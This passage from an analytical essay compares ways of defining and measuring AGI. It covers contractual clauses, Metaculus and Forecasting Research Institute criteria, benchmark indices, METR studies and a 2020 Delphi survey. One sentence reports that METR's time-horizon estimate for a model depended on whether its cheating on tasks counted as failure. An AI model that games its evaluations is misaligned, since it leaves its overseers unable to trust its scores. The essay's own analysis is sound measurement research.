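In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. The two companies apparently found it easier to agree on a date and a cap on the payments than to rely on a definition of AGI.

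Forecasters also need a definition, so that someone can decide when a forecast has come true. *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires one system to meet several criteria that a typical graduate could easily meet. One of them is a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A harder Metaculus question, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, requires the system to have general robotic abilities and to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it. Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed.

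The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Participants forecast whether most of the institute's expert panel would agree that such a system exists.

| Procedure | What is explicit | What people have to judge | Does it cover complex settings? |
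| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 panel | OpenAI must first declare AGI | Whether the system is an AGI, with no published criteria | Only if the panel decides to |
| Reported profit test | About $100 billion | Whether a system is able to earn it | Indirectly, through the market |
| Metaculus's harder question | A list of tests that one system must pass | Whether the system seems human and the test was fair | In part, since the judges react to the machine |
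| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th percentile in every occupation of one kind | Whether the system has reached that level | In principle, since managers and negotiators count |

Like dominance, the last two procedures need no weights, because the system must pass every part. But a system that beats professionals in every occupation except one doesn't qualify, so the weakest skill decides the result. The charter's criterion of "most economically valuable work" allows such gaps, but only because it implicitly weights occupations by economic value.

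None of these procedures tests how a system handles a crisis, except as part of an occupation that happens to include crises.

### Four measures of progress in 2026

The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well models do at hacking tasks, and published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. Naam used OpenAI's internal figures to judge how well agents do at real research. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited US Census figures on how many firms use AI.

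| Measure | Progress in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | On trend, at about 16 points a year against 14 to 15 before |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks | Above trend |
| OpenAI's real research tasks | Roughly flat, as Naam reads the figures |
| US firms that use AI | Up from 18% to 22% in eight months |

People can cite the cyber tasks to argue that progress is speeding up, or the research tasks to argue that it has stalled, and both claims could be true of the work they describe. A program can easily check whether an attack succeeded, which makes hacking easier to train for than research with no clear answer. Adoption also depends on budgets, laws and habits, so it could rise slowly while the models improve quickly. An adoption rate gives the same weight to a firm that uses AI once a week as to one that depends on it.

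The measures also use different units. Adoption rose by the equivalent of 6 percentage points a year, or about 35% a year, and neither figure can be compared directly with 16 points on Epoch's index.

The same code can show different rates of progress depending on whether it is measured by test scores or maintainers' approval. In METR's second comparison, approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. On Sphinx, one of the three projects, the difference was 21 points. On another, scikit-learn, approval rose 12 points a year faster than test scores, though chance could explain this. METR considers the evidence for the overall difference in trend weak. The difference shrank to 4 points when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

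Measures of useful work have their own problems. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models do speed programmers up, but that selection effects have made this kind of trial unreliable. Epoch AI instead asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into its public Codex code by June 2026. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced work that would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours. This method measures people working with AI, and it relies on AI models to judge the work.

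### Forecasts under different definitions

Two people who agree about the speed of progress can still forecast AGI for very different years if they define it differently. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a system to meet the easier set of criteria in August 2028 and the harder set in October 2032. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the difference in criteria probably explains most of the four-year gap. The forecast for the harder set had moved by only a month since March, when it was September 2032 according to Longterm Wiki.

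The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its best forecasters gave 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The gap between these dates and the Metaculus dates doesn't show how much later the experts expect AI to reach a given level of ability, because the forecasters and the definitions of AGI both differ. The survey's definition doesn't require a robot body, but it does require a machine to beat strong professionals in every desk job. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

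People who expect fast progress have less reason to argue about how to define AGI, because AI would meet different definitions closer together. Suppose one forecaster defines AGI by tasks that take a person a month and another by tasks that take a year. The longer tasks are 12 times as long, which is about 3.6 doublings. If the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles every four months, AI would meet the second definition about 14 months after the first, compared with more than three and a half years if it doubles every year.

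If AGI is defined as success at everything, its arrival date also depends on the skill that takes longest to develop. AI has progressed quickly at coding, so a forecaster who looks only at coding will expect this kind of AGI too soon if AI's ability to work with people improves as slowly as its driving has.

### What forecasters thought in 2020

Researchers were already worried about how to measure overall progress before language models became widely used. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. They invited 32 experts in economics and forecasting. Fifteen took part in the first round, and 12 of them then rated the group's suggested questions and methods from 1 to 5.

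| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to evaluate overall AI progress | 3.93 | 3.0 |
| How to build a discipline like psychometrics for AI | 3.0 | 3.09 |
| Hybrid methods, combining statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Combining scores into metrics for comparison with humans | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Combining experts' opinions | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Item response theory | 3.0 | 4.5 |

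The experts rated evaluating overall progress as slightly more important than the average question (3.83) but less feasible (3.0 against 3.35). Hybrid methods were rated the most important method, but only six people rated them, and their ratings varied enough that the lead over the next methods could easily be chance. The raters were also judging ways to make forecasts, which isn't quite the same as grading what a system can do now.

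Only two of the experts rated item response theory, the approach from educational testing on which Epoch later based its index. They considered it very feasible but not especially important. They were right about feasibility, since Epoch built such an index. Whether they underrated its importance depends on how well the index predicts what AI can do outside the benchmarks.

### One index, a profile, or an index with expert review

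A single index is the easiest way to follow progress, since a program can update it whenever a developer releases a model. It is least useful to a buyer whose work differs from the tests, or who is choosing between two models that are good at different things.

A profile with separate scores for the four kinds of setting would let the buyer apply her own weights, but each score would be based on fewer tests. If one benchmark's result is typically off by 8 points, an average over 40 independent benchmarks is off by about 1.3 and an average over 10 by about 2.5. Testers would also have to decide which kind of setting each task belongs to, which depends partly on the agent. Most of the profile would currently be blank, because there are very few tests of complex settings and almost none of crises.

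The third option is to keep the index and have experts check it. METR did this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and also judged that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. The time horizon alone couldn't have shown how risky the model was. But METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, so the review wasn't fully independent.

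The research on clinicians and formulas suggests that experts could easily make an index worse by adjusting it whenever the result feels wrong. They are more useful for finding facts that the formula can't take into account. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended greatly on whether cheating counted as failure, and a score doesn't show whether a model cheated.

Experts can also check a random sample of the work instead of all of it. Suppose model P passes the tests in 600 of 1,000 attempts. Reviewers read 100 of the passing attempts and accept 50, so about 30% of all P's attempts are probably fit to use. Model Q passes in only 500 of 1,000 attempts, but reviewers accept 70 of the 100 they read, which gives an estimate of 35%. Q therefore ranks above P after review, even though P passes the tests more often. At 18 minutes each, the 200 reviews take 60 hours, compared with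 330 hours for reading all 1,100 passing attempts.

A 5-point lead could still be luck with samples of this size. To be reasonably confident that Q is better, the testers would need about 230 reviews for each model. They would also have to review each new model's work, because the share of passing work that is fit to use varies by model. The estimate is slightly too low if the tests reject some good work, though METR found this for only 1 of the 27 problems it checked.

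This method suits code because a reviewer can judge a change soon after the agent finishes it. A reviewer can also say whether an agent's pricing plan looks sensible, but she won't know whether it worked until customers and rivals have responded, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it.
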